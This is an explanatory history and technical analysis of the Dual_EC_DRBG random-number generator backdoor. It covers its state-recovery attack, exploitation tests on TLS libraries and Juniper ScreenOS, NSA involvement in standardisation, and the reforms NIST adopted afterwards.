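The attacker can now run the generator himself. Whoever creates the constants P and Q can easily know d by choosing it first and then calculating P from Q. Anyone else would have to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem to find it. Brown and Gjøsteen's *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator* recommended choosing Q verifiably at random, for example by deriving it from a hash function, so that others can check that no one had the chance to pick d.

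The attack is easy to follow on the small curve, with d = 3 and therefore P = 3Q = (10, 6). Suppose the generator's state is 5. It computes 5Q = (9, 16) and outputs 9. The attacker sees only the 9 and proceeds as follows:

- He computes 9³ + 2 × 9 + 2 = 749, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 17. Both 1 and 16 have a square that leaves remainder 1, so the point is (9, 1) or (9, 16).
- He multiplies by 3. The first point gives (3, 1) and the second gives (3, 16), so the next state is 3 in either case.
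- He computes 3Q = (10, 6) and predicts that the next output will be 10.

The generator meanwhile computes 5P, which is 15Q or (3, 16). Its new state is 3, and it outputs 10.

On P-256 the attacker must also guess the 16 missing bits, which gives 65,536 possible x-coordinates. About half of these don't correspond to a point on the curve, so he has around 32,768 points to try. For each one he calculates what the generator would produce next and compares it with the real output that follows. Aris Adamantiadis published a program for the basic attack in December 2013, using his own constants. It took about 18 seconds on one processor core.

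### The change of March 2007

The standard lets a program mix extra data, such as the time, into the generator with each request. The generator hashes this additional input and XORs it with the state before the next update. In the original version of June 2006, this often defeated the back door even if the attacker could guess the input.

Suppose the additional input in the small example hashes to 2. The state is still 5 after the output of 9, and 5 XOR 2 is 7, so the generator will use 7P for its next state. The attacker can calculate 5P from the output, but he doesn't know that the multiple is 5, so he can't tell which multiple the XOR will produce. On a full-sized curve, he has no obvious way to get from one point to the other.

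The March 2007 version added one more update at the end of each request. After outputting 9, the generator now immediately computes x(5P), which is 3, and keeps it as its state until the next request. The attacker can also compute this number, XOR it with his guess at the additional input and continue.

| | 2006 version | 2007 version |
|---|---|---|
| State left after the output of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Can the attacker calculate it? | No | Yes |
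| State XOR additional input of 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Next state | 6 | 10 |
| Next output | 16 | 7 |

The official reason for the change was "backtracking resistance". Someone who stole the state from a computer running the 2006 version could recalculate the last number it had produced. The weakness was real but small, because the next request with unpredictable additional input removed it. Bernstein and colleagues argued that mixing in the additional input right after each output, then updating once, would have been a simpler and faster fix that didn't help an attacker with d. But an extra update is also an obvious repair, so the change is weak evidence of intent.

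The change mattered only for programs that used guessable additional input and requested at most 30 bytes at a time. If a program requested more, the attacker could use the first 30 bytes to predict the rest under either version. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, 2014) found that none of the attacks they carried out depended on the change.

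### Tests on web encryption

The attack also requires a program to reveal enough consecutive output. In April 2014, Checkoway and colleagues posted a demonstration that the attack worked in practice, using constants they had generated themselves. The next month, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told a conference that he had challenged critics to do this and that nobody had.

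An attacker who knows the back door can use it against web connections protected by TLS. At the start of each connection, the server sends a session identifier and 28 random bytes unencrypted. It also generates a secret number for the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. If these values come from Dual_EC, the attacker can use the public ones to find the generator's state, then calculate the secret number and decrypt the connection, even from a recording made long before. If the server signs with DSA (the algorithm in the Digital Signature Standard) or its elliptic-curve version, the attacker can also recover the server's permanent signing key and impersonate the server.

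The researchers did not know d for the official constants, so they used a random number to calculate a new Q whose d they knew, and put this Q into four widely used software libraries. Two were versions of RSA Security's BSAFE. The others were Microsoft's SChannel and a version of OpenSSL that had passed FIPS validation. The table gives the longest time each attack could take on a 16-processor cluster.

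| Library and situation | What the attacker must guess | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 bits, at up to 30 positions | 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, with a recording of earlier connections | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, with one connection only | About 34 bits | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL after a repair, process number and counter known | 16 bits, and the time to the microsecond | 1 second |
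| OpenSSL after a repair, process number unknown | The same and 15 more bits | 83 minutes |

Small programming decisions account for most of the variation in how hard the attack is. The C version of BSAFE saved unused random bytes for the next request, so the session identifier and the server's random bytes together always contained a complete 30-byte output. The Java version did not use Dual_EC for its session identifier. That left only 28 consecutive bytes of output, so the attacker had to guess 32 bits instead of 16. SChannel altered the first four bytes of its identifier before sending it.

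OpenSSL mixed the time, a counter and a process number into each request, and every unknown bit of the counter would have doubled the attacker's work. Its certified version also had a bug that shut Dual_EC down as soon as someone switched it on. The certification tests missed the bug because it did not occur in the library's test mode. OpenSSL therefore probably had few Dual_EC users, if any.

Most of the attacks would have cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar in electricity per connection, so an agency with d could have afforded to decrypt a great many connections. These tests could not show whether any agency had d. The number of exposed web servers may have been small. Only BSAFE used Dual_EC by default, and a scan of 8 million servers found 386 with the distinctive mark of its Java version. The scan would have missed servers running the C version the team studied, which left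 no such mark.

The substitution also showed that anyone who can change Q in a product can give themselves a back door. According to Paterson (2017), unknown people apparently did this to Juniper's network equipment in 2012.

### Bias in the output

Before the standard was final, researchers had found a separate flaw in Dual_EC that required no secret to exploit. About half of all possible numbers are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve. On the small curve, only nine of the 17 possible values appear, and 1 is not among them, so an output of 1 would prove that the numbers came from somewhere else. Dropping 16 bits hides most of this pattern because each shortened output matches 65,536 full-length numbers. But some shortened outputs match slightly more points than others, so the generator produces them slightly more often.

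In *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006) turned this into a test. For each 240-bit block, they counted the points that would produce it. On average, a random block has 65,536 such points and a Dual_EC block has 65,537. They guessed that a block came from the generator if its count was above 65,536. The guess was right 50.08% of the time for one block and about 54.9% of the time for 4,000 blocks, which took two and a half hours to analyse on one computer. They also reported that Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, had independently found a way to predict the generator's next bit with an advantage of 0.0011 over guessing.

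Brown and Gjøsteen estimated that if the generator drops k bits, the best possible test has an advantage of about 1/√(2π × 2ᵏ). For 16 bits this is 1/641, which agrees with the count of points. They argued that such a small bias would do no harm when a program used the output for keys or nonces, but made Dual_EC unsuitable for directly masking a message.

The bias undermined the main argument for using Dual_EC. Even with every known optimisation, it was about a hundred times slower than the other generators in the standard. Its supporters justified the slowness by the extra assurance they expected from its mathematical basis. NIST claimed in its draft that an attacker would have to solve the elliptic-curve problem to break the generator, but it gave no proof, and Schoenmakers and Sidorenko had distinguished the output from random bits without solving it. Farashahi, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko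 (2006) also presented a modified version, which they proved secure under a standard assumption, in *Efficient Pseudorandom Generators Based on the DDH Assumption*.

The simplest remedy was to output fewer bits. If the generator had dropped 80 bits instead of 16, the formula would give an advantage of about one in 2.8 trillion. An attacker who knew d would also have had to try up to 2⁸⁰ x-coordinates rather than 2¹⁶, making the back door useless for ordinary surveillance. Shumow and Ferguson recommended shorter outputs for this reason in 2007. NIST had received Gjøsteen's criticism in March 2006, while it was still editing the standard, but kept the longer output.

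Brown and Gjøsteen proved that the points Dual_EC computes look random if two mathematical conjectures are true, but their proof assumed that Q was chosen at random. They noted that an adversary who knew d could recover the generator's state immediately. The proof therefore did not rule out a back door in the standard, because users could not check how its Q had been chosen.

### A definition of back-doored generators

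The bias was a defect from a saboteur's point of view too, since it drew critics' attention to the generator. In 2015 Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, worked out what a better back door would look like. Under their definition, the designer creates public constants together with a secret. Anyone who has only the constants must be unable to distinguish the output from random. Someone with the secret must be able to do one of the following:

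- distinguish the output from random
- find the current state, and so predict all later outputs
- use any one output to calculate any other, whether earlier or later

Dual_EC allows the second of these. Its constants are P and Q, and its secret is d. Because of the bias in its output, it only roughly meets the condition about people without the secret.

Dodis and colleagues proved that a generator with such a back door can exist if and only if public-key encryption with random-looking ciphertexts exists. Each output is in effect the generator's next state, encrypted with the attacker's public key. Dual_EC follows the Diffie–Hellman key exchange almost exactly. The user's computer publishes sQ, the attacker's public value is P = dQ, and both can calculate the shared secret sP, from which the user's computer takes its next state.

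The same proof shows how to build back-doored generators whose output has no bias. Statistical tests could not detect such a back door, so a reviewer would have to examine the design and ask where its constants came from. The result also makes public-key mathematics in a generator a warning sign, since faster designs based on hash functions or ordinary ciphers don't need it. The result may also explain why nobody has reported a back-doored generator built only from those simpler parts.

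Hashing the output would stop the attack on Dual_EC, but not an attack by a designer who knew in advance which hash function the user would choose. Such a designer could build a generator that produces candidate outputs until it finds one whose hash begins with a particular bit, and so leaks its state one bit at a time. Dodis and colleagues showed that a user can prevent this by including in the hash a random value chosen after the generator was designed, even if the attacker later learns the value.

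*Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) then showed that designers could build stronger back doors than Dodis and colleagues had considered. Another defence is to combine the outputs of several generators. *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* (Ball, Dodis and Goldin, 2023) concluded that efficient ways to do this without a random value probably exist, but that researchers probably can't prove them secure from standard assumptions.

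## How Dual_EC became a standard and was used

Software companies had little technical reason to choose Dual_EC, which was much slower than the alternatives and produced slightly biased output. It spread because three standards bodies approved it and because, by several accounts, the US government paid for its use or asked for it as a customer.

### From a banking committee to ISO and NIST

Work on the standard began around 1998 in a committee that wrote security rules for banks under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body. John Kelsey recalled in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the committee had made little progress by the time he joined it for NIST in 2003. The work eventually became mainly a project of NIST and the NSA, with some help from Canada's signals-intelligence agency.

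The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had its own draft on random numbers, which did not include Dual_EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it, and most comments asked for minor corrections. The United States objected to the whole document, saying it lacked depth, and offered a 153-page replacement based on ANSI's unfinished text. Bernstein and colleagues found that the replacement described Dual_EC in full, with the same constants P and Q that NIST later adopted. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included Dual_EC.

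*Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) argues that the NSA went to ANSI and ISO before NIST to avoid academic cryptographers. ANSI charged high membership fees and ISO admitted only national standards bodies, so few academics took part in either. Kelsey also thought ANSI's "public review" was "not very public", but he gave this as a reason for moving the work to NIST, whose publications are free. The choice of venues reduced early scrutiny, but the evidence that the NSA intended this is indirect.

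NIST held a public workshop on random numbers in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual_EC. NIST published a draft standard in December 2005, allowed six and a half weeks for comments and issued the final version, Special Publication 800-90, in June 2006. Dual_EC was one of the four random number generators in the standard.

The publication listed two authors, Kelsey and Elaine Barker, both NIST employees. Kelsey later explained in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that the NSA had supplied two of the four generators, including Dual_EC, and that the publication's NSA co-authors were named only in the acknowledgements. As with the Digital Signature Standard in 1991, outsiders could not easily tell that the NSA had designed the algorithm.

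NIST relied on the NSA for the mathematics. In notes on a draft, which NIST later released under the Freedom of Information Act, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys" or two other colleagues. Beside a passage recommending Dual_EC to very cautious designers, he added "I'm really blowing smoke here". He admitted these limits to his colleagues while drafting the main argument for an algorithm he could not evaluate.

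### Where Q came from

On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied within half an hour that P was the curve's usual starting point and that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". Anyone who knew that private key could calculate d, the secret number that makes the generator predictable. On the small curve used earlier, for example, Q is 13P, and anyone who knows the number 13 can easily work out that P is 3Q.

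Johnson added that Q could have been generated in the same way as a standard starting point, which would have made it much harder for the designers to know d. But he said that "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

If the NSA already owned devices that used its Q, it might have had an ordinary reason to keep that Q. That would not explain why the agency told Johnson to keep quiet about the alternative, and Bernstein and colleagues could hardly imagine a legitimate reason for that.

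### What insiders knew before 2007

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom, who took part in the ANSI discussions, had found the back door by January 2005. That month, Certicom applied for a patent on both using Dual_EC to give a third party access to keys and ways to prevent such access. Certicom noted in the application that web encryption sends random values unencrypted, which are useful for exploiting the back door.

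The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department in spring 2005 to ask whether it should be kept secret. The same kind of review had led to the secrecy orders on Davida's and Nicolai's inventions. The department recommended against a secrecy order in February 2006, and the NSA did the same for a later version in April 2007. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew about the back door by April 2005. That date is less certain because the referral they cite went to the Defense Department, the NSA's parent department, but the NSA would have learned of the problem from the ANSI committee that year anyway.

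The full patent application appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST issued its standard, but it attracted almost no attention until December 2013. Brown later said that he had tried to publicize the possibility of a back door, "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a 2006 paper. He had expected publicity to make the committees withdraw P and Q.

Ferguson reported the problem to the ANSI committee in 2005, two years before he and Shumow warned the public. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices using those points to qualify for FIPS validation, and that it thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. Kelsey recalled that the back door "didn't seem like a real threat" to the committee. He also said that the obvious solution would have been to replace P and Q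 with verifiably random points, but that at least one vendor had already built a product with the original ones.

### The validation rule

NIST added an appendix that explained how users could generate their own points, but advised them to use the official ones "to avoid using potentially weak points". The standard also required the official points in any application that needed FIPS validation, which removed most of the appendix's value. In FIPS validation, an accredited laboratory checks whether a product follows NIST's standards, and federal agencies may buy only cryptographic products that have passed. The laboratories' test instructions covered only the official points.

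A company could therefore protect itself by choosing its own points or get its version of Dual_EC certified, but not both. The rule was already in ANSI's June 2004 draft, and the editors left it unchanged when they added the appendix. This may have been an oversight, but it had the same effect as a deliberate restriction. Kelsey said in 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had generated points by the recommended method.

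NIST could have dropped Dual_EC, or recommended a new Q and kept the NSA's Q as an option for that agency's existing devices. It did neither, even after Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007. Schneier wrote in *Wired* that November that nobody should use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied to him, "We have no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'".

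Kostyuk and Landau point out that NIST had looked for evidence of corruption instead of asking whether corruption was possible. The lack of evidence meant little, because P and Q would look the same whether or not someone had kept d. Kelsey later blamed NIST's reliance on the NSA's elliptic-curve expertise, and an editing committee that discounted outside criticism and included a "champion" of Dual_EC.

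NIST's outside reviewers in 2014 differed in how harshly they judged the agency. One, quoted in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, wrote that NIST had ignored two red flags, either of which should have led it to remove Dual_EC, and that NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. Another, Bart Preneel, called including the generator a serious mistake but found NIST's explanations plausible. He also noted that NIST had not documented all its decisions properly and that the reviewers had not seen the source documents.

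### The disclosures of 2013

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme called the SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project. Its aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing "policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies".

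The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers found in a NIST standard in 2007. The article did not name Dual_EC, but no other standard fitted the description. It also reported that the agency had written the standard, pushed it on ISO and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". NIST advised against using Dual_EC later that month.

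Cryptographers had suspected a back door in Dual_EC for years. They were more surprised to find the generator in dozens of products on NIST's validation list, since many had assumed that nobody used it after 2007. Most vendors had simply included all four of NIST's generators. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reported that Microsoft and Cisco made other generators the default. OpenSSL added Dual_EC at the request of an unnamed sponsor that wanted to meet NIST's standards, but OpenSSL's project manager did not expect anyone to use it.

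RSA Security's BSAFE library used Dual_EC by default, and other companies included the library in their products. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the preferred generator. RSA disputed the story, but the cryptographer Matthew Green, who took part in the 2014 tests on BSAFE, found it unclear what the company was denying. He acknowledged in Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that RSA might have chosen Dual_EC innocently because it was a NIST standard. Even if the NSA paid for the default setting, that would not prove that RSA knew about a back door.

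BSAFE also supported an optional extension to web encryption called Extended Random, which an NSA employee and an outside consultant had proposed in 2008 with Defense Department funding. It made each side send more random bytes unencrypted. With the most common version of Dual_EC, the extra bytes could cut an attacker's work from about two billion trials to about 33,000. The stated reason for the extension was that the existing 28 bytes were too few for high-security uses, but Bernstein and colleagues knew of no attack that came close to exploiting that length. The extension never became a standard, and in a 2012 survey only about one connection in 77,000 requested it.

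### The NSA's defence and the evidence against it

Richard George, the technical director of the NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, said in May 2014 that the NSA wanted Dual_EC in the standard so that it could use the generator itself. He had told the standard's authors that "nobody else is gonna use it, because it looks ugly, it's really slow", and that other users could choose their own parameters.

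This agrees with what the NSA told the ANSI committee in 2005 about existing devices. But the validation rule prevented vendors from choosing their own parameters for certified products, and the reported payment to RSA would have encouraged the wider use that George said he did not expect. By 2015 the NSA had not commented publicly on either point or on its instructions to Johnson. George worked on protecting American communications, so he may have described his own branch's motives accurately without knowing what the agency's codebreakers wanted.

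| Claim | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA designed Dual_EC and supplied P and Q | Statements by Kelsey | Documented |
| The NSA rejected a safer way to choose Q and discouraged discussion of it | Johnson's email of 2004 | Documented, by one participant |
| The NSA had a programme to influence encryption standards | NSA documents from Snowden | Documented |
| The NSA paid RSA to make Dual_EC the default | Reuters | Reported, but disputed by RSA |
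| The NSA kept the secret number d | Press accounts of classified memos, and the agency's conduct | Inferred, but likely |
| The NSA used d to read particular messages | No public example | Unknown |

The NSA probably kept d. If it had only wanted a generator for its own devices, it would have had no need to suppress talk of a safer Q or to pay a company to promote the algorithm. But nobody outside the agency has seen d, and the published extracts about influencing standards describe a general programme without explaining how the NSA chose these two points.

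### The Juniper back door

The American company Juniper Networks made NetScreen firewalls, which many banks, telephone companies and government agencies used. The firewalls ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices as it crosses the internet. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC to the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS, using its own Q instead of NIST's. ScreenOS also appeared to have a second safeguard, because it was designed to use Dual_EC only to supply starting values for an older generator called X9.31.

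Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an updated version of a 2016 paper, reconstructed the code from dozens of ScreenOS releases and found that the second safeguard had never worked:

1. When a program asked for random bytes, ScreenOS took 32 bytes from Dual_EC as new starting values for X9.31. It stored them temporarily in the same place as the final output.
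2. This step left a counter at 32.
3. X9.31 should have replaced the stored bytes, working until the same counter passed 31. The counter was already past 31, so X9.31 never ran.
4. The program received the 32 bytes straight from Dual_EC.

The same release made the attack easier in other ways. ScreenOS had previously sent 20-byte nonces when it set up a VPN connection, but an attacker needs at least 26 bytes. The new version sent 32-byte nonces. It also prepared nonces in advance, usually before the secret keys, so an eavesdropper could often decrypt a connection from a recording of it alone. The researchers believed that Juniper's own engineers had made these changes, but they could not tell from the software whether anyone had intended the combination.

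In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q in the source code and changed the expected answer in a self-test to match. Anyone who knew the secret number behind the new Q could then read VPN traffic. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) collected early reactions from experts, one of whom compared the attack to breaking in and changing the locks on an existing back door. Customers could not detect the change by testing the output, because it looked as random as before.

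To check their analysis, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device and installed a Q whose secret they knew. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one from its recorded traffic. In the older of the two protocols that ScreenOS used to agree on keys, the attacker also had to guess the password if the two sides shared one, and a mode that encrypted the nonces stopped the attack.

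After NIST's warning in 2013, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS was safe because it used Juniper's own points and passed the output through X9.31. By then Juniper was shipping the intruder's Q, and X9.31 still was not running. The testing laboratory had also missed the X9.31 failure and certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator, which may explain how Juniper could use its own Q despite the validation rule.

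Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Its first repair simply restored the original Q. It agreed to remove Dual_EC only after the press reported the researchers' findings.

### What Congress and the press found out

In June 2020, three senators and 13 members of the House of Representatives asked Juniper for the results of its investigation. Juniper Networks (2020) replied that it believed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" had altered the code, and that Dual_EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Green told CyberScoop (*After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*) that this was technically true, because the hackers did not use Dual_EC to break in, but that it missed the larger point. Once inside, they could use Dual_EC to read customers' traffic after replacing a few constants. Without Dual_EC, according to Checkoway and colleagues,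 an intruder would generally have had to make extensive changes that were easier to detect.

SecurityWeek reported that Juniper also said it had added Dual_EC at the request of a customer, which it did not name, and that nobody involved in the decision still worked there. Bloomberg identified the customer as the Defense Department, citing a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees. They said that the Pentagon had made Dual_EC a condition of some future contracts and that Juniper's engineers knew of the suspected back door. The Pentagon declined to discuss its relationship with the company.

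Even if Bloomberg's sources are right, the Pentagon's motive is unclear, because Juniper's own Q would have shut out an agency that knew only the secret behind the official one. Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q, so outsiders cannot rule out that someone knew the secret behind it, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

Citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation, Bloomberg also reported that APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had changed Q. The group stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. It later returned and altered the code on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper detected the 2012 breach but thought the hackers wanted only trade secrets. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence.

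Bloomberg says that the group added a secret master password in 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found the password in a release from April 2013, which is stronger evidence. No victim other than Juniper has come forward. Customers could not tell whether anyone had decrypted their traffic during the three years that ScreenOS contained the intruder's Q.

According to FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021), members of Congress then asked the NSA what law, if any, would allow it to put vulnerabilities into NIST-certified algorithms and hide them from NIST. They also wanted a "lessons learned" report that NSA officials had mentioned to Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018. Claims Journal's *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About 'Back Doors' in Tech Products* (2020) reports that the agency has since said it cannot find the report.

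## How standards bodies tried to regain trust

Before it standardised Dual_EC, NIST had already found a more credible way to choose an algorithm. Between 1997 and 2000 it ran an open contest for a cipher to replace DES, and people around the world now use the winner. It did not hold such a contest for its random-number generators.

### The contest for a new cipher

Smid, who led the project at NIST, writes in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that the agency began from a weak position. The Clipper chip had made it look like an opponent of the companies that sold encryption, and some people wanted industry to write its own standards. Smid's team concluded that a cipher designed and evaluated by the government would struggle to win acceptance.

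In January 1997 NIST announced that it wanted an unclassified, published cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It asked the public to comment on the requirements before it called for designs. Seventy-three people attended a workshop that April. They settled the question of key length, a longstanding complaint about DES, by asking for mandatory keys of 128 and 256 bits. The call for entries in September added a 192-bit option. Each entrant had to supply a full specification, source code, an analysis of known attacks and legal statements about patents.

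NIST had no money to pay outside researchers, so it could offer only prestige to the winner of its cipher competition and plenty of topics for papers to everyone else. It received 21 submissions, of which 15 were complete, from ten countries. At conferences in California, Rome and New York, the designers answered questions from people trying to break their ciphers.

By the Rome meeting in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 candidate ciphers. They compared the others by security margin, the gap between the number of rounds a cipher uses and the largest number anyone can break. DES had no margin left because Biham and Shamir's attack covered all 16 rounds. Attendees also filled in a form saying which ciphers should go forward. NIST treated the answers as unofficial, but the five ciphers with the best results became its finalists.

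| Cipher | Submitted by | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen (Belgium) | 77 | 1 |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories (United States) | 79 | 6 |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier, John Kelsey and four others (United States) | 64 | 3 |
| MARS | IBM (United States) | 58 | 6 |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen (Britain, Israel, Norway) | 52 | 7 |
| E2, in sixth place | Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (Japan) | 27 | 13 |

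At the last conference, in April 2000, the five finalists' design teams said which cipher they would choose if not their own. Four named Rijndael, provided it had at least 18 rounds. NIST kept the original 10 to 14 rounds, depending on key length.

On 2 October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, although some Europeans had predicted that it would pick IBM's entry because the two had worked together on DES. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes the evaluation in detail. No finalist had a significant known weakness, so performance weighed heavily, and Rijndael ran well on everything from large computers to smart cards.

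### Why people trusted AES although the NSA took part

Before the AES contest started, NIST asked the NSA whether it objected, and it did not. Miles Smid of NIST worried that if the agency entered, a win would make the contest look rigged and a loss would embarrass the agency's staff. The NSA did not enter, but it wrote hardware versions of the finalists and reported on their speed.

If the NSA found a classified weakness in a candidate, NIST might have to drop that candidate without saying why. The two agencies discussed this problem but never found a good answer, though Smid says the situation did not arise. Users had more reason to fear that the NSA would find a weakness in the winner and keep it secret. The contest could not rule this out, and the designers of DES had kept an attack secret for about 20 years.

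People could trust AES without relying on the NSA's honesty. Two Belgians designed it and explained their choices, including the formula behind its S-box. Many of the people who examined it could have advanced their careers by breaking it, and some had rival ciphers to promote. The NSA later approved AES for secret information and, with longer keys, for top-secret information. A hidden weakness would therefore have put the government's own messages at risk if anyone else found it.

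Contests also take a great deal of expert time. NIST held another from 2007 to 2012 for a hash function, SHA-3. In *Standardization for the black hat*, a satirical talk from a saboteur's point of view, Bernstein put the number of cryptographers involved at 200. NIST published about a dozen other cryptographic documents over the same period, which the same people had little time to check. Researchers caught a severe flaw in one design, EAX Prime, just before NIST standardised it. A similar lack of scrutiny may have helped Dual_EC, which was part of a long document and had no rival designers attacking it.

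### The review after Dual_EC

NIST advised against using Dual_EC in September 2013 and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the generator from a draft in April 2014 and issued the revised standard without it in June 2015. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2014) counted 73 certificates that NIST had issued for Dual_EC implementations between July 2008 and March 2014. If the count is right, NIST was still certifying the generator six months after advising against it.

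NIST's director then asked the agency's outside advisory board to examine how it wrote standards. The board recruited seven experts, including Ron Rivest of MIT and Vint Cerf of Google. They wrote individual reports because the law on federal advisory committees did not let them issue a joint one. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (2014), in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, drew on these for its main recommendations:

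- NIST may ask for the NSA's advice, but it must be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary.
- It should hire more cryptographers and make more use of outside experts.
- It should document its decisions openly and hold competitions where they are appropriate.
- Its senior managers should review the requirement to work with the NSA, and ask for changes where it keeps NIST from developing the best standards independently.

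Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reported that the experts blamed too little expertise inside NIST and too much trust in the NSA. NIST did not dispute this, and Kelsey (2014), in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, told other cryptographers that there were "many reasons we should have rejected or modified" Dual_EC. The board praised NIST's openness and believed that it had reconstructed events in good faith, though NIST had held no formal internal investigation. The experts could explain why NIST accepted Dual_EC, but the NSA's own procedures were outside their remit, so they could not explain why the agency had offered it.

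NIST first published a written account of its procedures in February 2014, revised it after the review, and issued the final version, IR 7977, in 2016. Smid lists the document's principles as openness, balance, transparency, integrity and technical merit. NIST also created a board to re-examine its older standards, starting with AES (Mouha and Dworkin, 2021, *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*). NIST made these commitments to itself and could revise them.

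The law has changed less. When NIST writes standards for federal computers, it must still consult the NSA, other agencies and the private sector, and try to make those standards complement the ones for national security systems. It does not have to follow the NSA's advice, but this was also true under the 1987 Act. NIST's independence therefore depends largely on having staff who can recognise bad advice.

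### Constants that anyone can check

After Dual_EC, cryptographers paid more attention to where a standard's constants come from. A designer can publish a starting value, called a seed, and derive the constant from it with a hash function. If the NSA had produced Q this way, it could not feasibly have known the secret number d, however many seeds it tried.

The method gives less protection against a designer who knows a secret attack that works on, say, one curve in a million. The designer can try seeds until one produces a weak curve, then publish only that seed. Careful designers therefore take their seeds from familiar numbers such as π, which seem to leave them no choice of seed.

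In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) showed that designers still have plenty of freedom to manipulate a standard when its seeds come from mathematical constants. They modelled the criteria behind the Brainpool curves, a German-led set of standard curves with seeds of this kind. Under plausible versions of those criteria, an attacker could steer the standard towards a weakness found in only one curve in a million.

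The designer's freedom comes from small decisions that nobody would question. Suppose he can choose among 16 familiar numbers, 8 hash functions, 16 ways to write the number in binary, 16 ways to move on when a candidate fails and 32 combinations of minor requirements. These choices allow 16 × 8 × 16 × 16 × 32 = 1,048,576 procedures, and he can offer an innocent explanation for any of them. If one curve in a million is weak, trying them all gives him about a 65% chance of finding at least one weak curve.

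The attack works only if the designer knows of a weakness that nobody else has found, and the paper does not claim that anyone does. Committees can reduce the risk by settling the whole procedure before anyone calculates results. Designers can also avoid permanent constants. ML-KEM, a newer NIST standard for agreeing on keys, derives its main public table of numbers from a fresh seed for each key, so it has no counterpart to Q.

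### How strong the signs of distrust are

NIST's elliptic curves, including the P-256 curve that Dual_EC used, come from seeds that the NSA supplied in the 1990s. Anyone can check that a seed produces its curve, but the NSA never explained how it chose the seeds. After the 2013 disclosures, some cryptographers, including Schneier, said they no longer trusted the constants. The evidence against the curves is weak. A saboteur would have needed to know of a whole class of weak curves that researchers who publish openly have not found in more than 25 years, and the NSA approved two of the curves for classified American messages.

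Many programs have since moved to Curve25519, which Bernstein designed and published in 2006 with a reason for each constant. The move does not clearly show distrust of NIST, because the curve is also fast and easier to program safely, and its spread began before 2013. NIST approved the curve in 2023.

The SHA-3 contest is a clearer case of distrust. In 2013 NIST proposed lowering some of the winning function's security levels to make it faster, and the function's designers supported the change. After the Snowden disclosures, critics suspected another attempt to weaken a standard, and NIST withdrew the proposal. The change was probably harmless, so NIST seems to have given up a technical improvement because people no longer believed its reasons.

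In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices with little computing power, and the United States proposed them to ISO, the international standards body. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, opposed the ciphers because they feared the NSA knew how to break them. The NSA said it believed both were secure and offered to drop the weaker versions. Delegates still turned the proposal down in 2018, although nobody had published a practical attack on the full ciphers.

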